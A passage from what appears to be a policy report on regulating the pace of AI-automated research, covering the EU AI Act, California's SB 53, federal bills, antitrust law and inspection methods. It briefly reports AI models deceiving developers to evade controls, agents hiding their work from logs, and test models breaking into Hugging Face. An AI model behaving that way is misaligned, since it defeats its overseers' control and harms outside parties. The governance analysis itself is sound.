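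Davidson's exception for a less cautious competitor suits the Stag Hunt because it lets a lab match a rival that has already started. But it also makes the bad outcome more likely, because a lab that wrongly believes its rival has started will start too. Verified accounts of computing power would reduce that risk.

Verification does not help if the labs disagree about the risk. A lab that estimates r at 1/4 will start regardless of what its rival does. If the damage is not cumulative, a rival that estimates r at 3/2 then does better by starting too, so one optimistic lab is enough to make both start. Conitzer thinks people do not yet understand the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to call it safe, which makes such disagreement likely.

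## Laws and outside inspection that reach internal development

A law can bind a lab that thinks the danger is small, but an agreement among labs cannot. However, legislators wrote most AI laws with products in mind, and automated research happens before there is a product, or without one. The laws in force by late 2026 mostly require labs to assess and disclose risks. The first bill in Congress that would allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow appeared at the end of that year.

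### An open question in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in Europe or put it to use there. It is unclear whether the Act also covers a model that a lab keeps for its own staff. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reviews the arguments on both sides.

The Act might cover internal use because its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. A lab that gives its engineers in Dublin a new coding agent might be doing that. The Act also applies to companies abroad if someone in the Union uses their system's output, so it might cover an agent that writes code in San Francisco once the Dublin office runs that code.

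Two exceptions in the Act could exempt internal models. One excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A lab could argue that the first covers a model used only for AI research, and that the second covers any unreleased model. The counterargument is that a company building its next product also has a commercial purpose, and that staff who rely on a model every day have already put it into service. Pistillo thinks the Act's scope and its exceptions can be reconciled, but still calls the question open.

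The heaviest safety duties apply to general-purpose models that are placed on the market. One of the Act's recitals would exempt a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. The exemption could therefore depend largely on whether a model that writes the training code for next year's product is "essential" to that product. It is easier to argue that the model is essential at a lab where AI leads a quarter of the research than at one where it only edits code comments.

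Once a model is on the European market, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. It is harder to say whether this duty covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never planned to sell.

Even where the Act applies, it sets safety conditions on internal development but does not limit its pace. The European Commission can fine a company, require it to reduce a risk, or take a model off the European market. A lab whose model was taken off that market could still use it for research in California.

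### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

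These duties mostly produce information. The bill's author described it as a transparency requirement in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

SB 53 could slow a lab indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a lab's framework included a limit on how fast it develops AI, breaking that limit would be illegal. But the lab could remove the limit whenever it wanted, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

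SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Anthropic's count, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If that count includes all later training, the law's internal-use duties don't cover those models.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over when the government can step in. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have revised it since the summer, so the table marks what comes from the July version.

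| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Point of entry | A developer counts once it starts training (July) | Approval before release | Tests before internal or external use |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
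| Power to stop | Suspend a model's development or deployment (July) | Refuse approval | Block release; emergency halt |
| Specific power over pace | None | None | Limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill with four cosponsors on July 23, seven weeks after that draft (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, LessWrong). According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it has "initiated training" of a model above 10^26 operations, so it can't avoid the law by keeping the model unreleased. The threshold has the same gap as California's.

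The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the July bill, says it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. This power could completely stop a lab's research on the model, but only in response to danger. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

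The definition of an incident also matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the earlier draft with the laws of California and New York. The draft's definition was broader in that it did not require actual harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Those incidents are the most likely to happen inside a lab during research, without hurting anyone outside.

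The MONITOR Act would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but the lab could apparently keep an unapproved one for its own researchers. Senator Schiff seems to want more. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted legislation to require every company to have them.

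### A power to limit growth

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of AI development. Its draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

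These would be real limits on pace. Holding Anthropic to its rate before late 2025 of 15.5 points a year on its capability index, instead of about 29, would slow its progress by 47%. A bound on inputs could be a cap on the computing power used for research, which would have the loopholes described earlier.

But the draft sets no limit itself. It lets CAISI impose one, and it has companies "specify" the bounds as well as obey them. Companies would have good reason to specify generous bounds, so the regulator would need to be able to reject them. A regulator that lacked staff, or answered to a president who wanted faster AI, might never impose a limit.

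Timing is the bill's greatest weakness. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace. At that rate, a lab would make almost three years' worth of its earlier progress in 18 months. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, but Jacobs describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Steady acceleration might never appear to pose such a danger on any particular day.

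The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, even if the developer has released nothing. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were undergoing an internal test. The threat of a lawsuit would encourage careful containment, but a lab that contained its agents well could still run its research as fast as it liked.

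Other proposals would prohibit more. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a September bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level AI department. Such a ban would limit how capable AI could become, but not how fast a lab could approach that limit. On December 7, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium's effect will depend on how it defines "self-improving", which could mean a closed loop without people or any lab whose agents write training code. None of the three federal bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state moratorium could remain in force alongside them.

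### Calls to pace or limit automated research

Much of this legislation followed public appeals, some of them from inside the labs. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask any lab to slow down yet.

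In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues divide the letter into three claims: full automation is close, it would be dangerous, and building the option to pace is a good response. They find some evidence for the first claim, but note that although Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a recent acceleration, Epoch AI's showed none as of August. The other two claims rest more on argument than on measurement. Fist, Khan and colleagues still favour preparing, partly because an unprepared government might react crudely, for example with a broad ban on new data centres.

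In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking the Senate for binding standards and more examination of models before they are deployed, "both internally and externally". On September 28, a group of heads of state called for an international institution to govern AI. The Finnish president's office published their statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

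The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed this but wanted a limit on the research itself. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. Brakel took this position from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel also asked for investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between China and the United States, and warned governments against shielding AI companies from liability.

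Brakel's demand would slow the leading labs immediately if they complied, whereas an institution can set standards and send inspectors without slowing anyone. Brakel did not specify which uses of AI count as recursive self-improvement or what results would be enough to end the limit, so a government would have to decide both before following this advice. The heads of state left themselves more time, which is easier to agree on but loses some of the benefit if research is already accelerating.

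### Sorting the Institute for Progress blueprint

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations for preparing for automated AI research. The table sorts them by what they would do.

| Main aim | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back foreign rivals and thieves, or watch them | Stricter chip controls, action against distillation, security for weights, monitoring of foreign computing | 7 |
| Make US labs disclose or manage risks | Public information on automation, a transparency law, federal guidelines | 3 |
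| Develop ways to verify AI work | Test sites, prizes, a fully verifiable data centre | 5 |
| Strengthen the US government | A CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, clearer roles for agencies | 2 |
| Protect society | Cybersecurity and biosecurity | 2 |
| Expand electricity and data centres | More power, easier construction | 2 |
| Cooperate with other countries | Talks with China, work among national AI institutes | 2 |

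Seven recommendations target foreign rivals or thieves, and three target the labs' own conduct. None would directly slow an American lab, although strict security for model weights might do so as a side effect. The two on electricity and data centres would probably speed the labs up by letting them run more chips.

The blueprint includes a conditional limit. The government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, policy would give it an incentive to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. This would slow the dangerous work if the incentive were strong enough and the lab couldn't just relabel projects. But Fist and colleagues expect that AI research "paced" this way might still improve capabilities much faster than today. They want to prevent a jump like Claude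 Mythos from happening every day, a much looser limit than returning to the pace of 2025.

Their five verification projects may affect the pace of development more than the guidelines do. A country can't safely accept a limit on its labs if it can't check that the other side's labs are complying. The same equipment could be used to verify a strict limit or a loose one, and it would take time to build, which is a reason to start before anyone has agreed on the limit.

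### The charge of regulatory capture

Labs that ask for regulation invite suspicion. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that included a waiting period before new models could help build the next ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, then called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, typically when large companies support requirements that small competitors can't afford to meet.

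In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates protested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The critics objected that the rules would be too lenient on Anthropic, rather than too harsh on newcomers.

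The labs argue that a law would also bind less careful rivals, which answers the main objection to one lab slowing down on its own. A law can also impose the penalties that a voluntary deal lacks.

The two-lab model shows what each lab would give up. Suppose both labs have equally strong AI of their own, so that the leader moves at 2 and the gap settles at 0.8. If a law cuts each lab's a to 0.25, the leader moves at 1.25 and the gap settles at 0.5. Measured in time, the lead is

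0.8 / 2 = 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 years

in both cases, or a little under five months. The shared limit slows both labs by the same proportion and leaves their order alone. Sacks's charge has some force here, because a leader might like a rule that preserves its place. But the leader pays for that with slower progress, which it would not do under a rule that only kept others out.

A rule with high fixed costs is more suspect because it can favor large companies. If every developer needed the same expensive audit, a lab with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might not survive. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act reduce this problem by reserving their heavier duties for companies with large revenues or large AI spending. A company just below those thresholds could then catch up with the labs above them, so a pace limit would need to cover newcomers by the time they reached the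 frontier.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Labs that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors plainly agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful.

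Authorities have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. EU competition law lists limits on technical development as a possible violation.

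Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, labs that agreed to an AI slowdown would be holding back one that they believe may endanger it. EU law can exempt an agreement that brings enough benefit to consumers, and American courts tend to be more lenient with shared safety standards than with limits on output. But the labs could not be sure of winning, and private plaintiffs in the United States can collect three times their losses.

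Some routes carry much less antitrust risk. Each lab can decide on its own to slow down, and labs can lobby together for a law. If a statute sets the limit, the labs are complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves. Congress could also exempt a defined safety agreement, but the nearest provision among the recent proposals is far narrower. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have extended a law that lets companies share information on cyber threats without antitrust concerns. That would cover telling a rival about a software flaw, but not agreeing when to start the next training run.

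Competition law therefore strengthens the case for legislation, though it does little to excuse a lab that could slow down by itself. It also affects how labs check one another. Exchanging detailed accounts of their computing power might reveal their commercial plans, so labs should send those accounts to an independent auditor or a regulator instead.

### What inspectors could check

An inspector who wants to know whether a lab is keeping to a pace limit has four main sources of evidence.

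| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | How many chips ran, for how long, and on which declared jobs | Rented or hidden chips; research under a false label |
| Logs of agent work | Which tasks agents did and who approved them | Work outside the logged systems; agents that hide what they did |
| Training runs | Which models the lab made and how capable they are | Better software around an existing model; ideas tested at small scale |
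| Staff interviews | How people really work, and what the logs leave out | Anything staff don't know, have rehearsed or are afraid to mention |

Computing use is the best place for inspectors to start because chips need electricity, which can be metered. If a site draws 140 megawatts and its declared jobs account for only 100, inspectors know to ask about the other 40. Meter readings don't show what the chips were doing, so inspectors also need the job records. They can check a training record by taking two saved versions of the model and rerunning part of the training between them. If the declared code and data do not produce the later version from the earlier one, the record is false.

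Inspectors can't read everything, so the way they choose a sample matters. Suppose a lab has 10,000 jobs on record and hides forbidden research in one job that uses 5% of its computing power. If inspectors check 200 jobs at random, they have a 98% chance of missing it. If they instead pick 200 random moments of chip time and check what was running, that chance is 0.95^200, or less than one in 25,000. They still have to recognise the research as forbidden. A project labelled "safety evaluation" may also improve the next model, and deciding which purpose comes first takes an expert.

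Interviews help inspectors because researchers know which projects their managers care about, whether a halted run moved to another team, and whether anyone really reads the agents' work before approving it. But as agents take over more of the research, staff know less about it, and an honest researcher may repeat an agent's mistaken account. Inspectors should therefore compare interviews with logs and follow up on any discrepancies.

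None of these sources shows directly how fast the lab would have moved without the limit. Inspectors can verify that a lab waited 75 days or stayed within its share of chips. Estimating the limit's effect takes the kind of analysis METR did at Anthropic, which used a little over half a person-year. Repeating it four times a year at five labs would take about 11 person-years, which the budget that Fist and colleagues propose for CAISI would cover.

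Testing every new model would require far more government capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one regulatory blueprint, warns that a requirement to pass government assessment before release can be enforced only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allow. It adds that with about five frontier labs, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Testing internal models would add to the work, since labs make many more versions than they sell. A regulator that fell behind would have to either approve models without adequate testing or cause unintended delays for the labs.

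Legal authority matters as much as staff. OpenAI and Anthropic invited their outside assessors. An evaluator placed in a lab by law could return after a dispute, request records the company would rather withhold, and report to someone who can order a halt. The White House has moved some way in this direction. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. However, auditors hired by a lab still have an incentive to please it.

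### Evidence that would also help rivals

The more inspectors learn about how a lab speeds up its AI development, the more useful their notes become to its competitors. A list of the experiments that made training cheaper would save a competitor months of work. The blueprint from Fist and colleagues reflects this conflict, since it calls for labs to tell the public more about automated research and also to guard their technology more closely against foreign copying.

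A lab can publish a single figure for its speed of progress without revealing much about how it achieved it. To show that AI caused the acceleration, however, the lab has to describe what its agents contributed, and those details are the most valuable to a competitor. Anthropic, for instance, redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. A legal threshold based on overall speed would therefore be much easier to enforce in public than one that depends on the cause.

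SB 53 lets a lab remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. The lab has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The summaries that labs send the state about risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests. These rules protect the labs' methods, but they leave outsiders dependent on a state office that may not have the expertise to question what it receives.

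A better arrangement would let inspectors see all the evidence and publish their conclusions, noting what they could not discuss. Nuclear inspectors did something similar when they counted warheads under covers that hid the design. Inspectors at an AI lab could publish the share of chips used for capabilities research and the dates when staff began using each model, but keep the experiments confidential. They could release more once rivals had found the same methods or moved past them.

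Inspectors would need strict secrecy rules. An agency that held the research notes of five frontier labs would be a better target for spies than any single lab, and an evaluator who left for a competitor would take a lot of knowledge with them. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading sensitive records only at the lab and taking away only their findings. A waiting period before they could work for a competing lab would also help, but would make it harder to recruit the few people who can do the job.

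Publishing the speed of progress may intensify the race, since a rival that learns a leader has doubled its pace may spend more to keep up. But secrecy can also push rivals to race, and without a verified figure, a lab that keeps to a limit gets no credit for it from the others.
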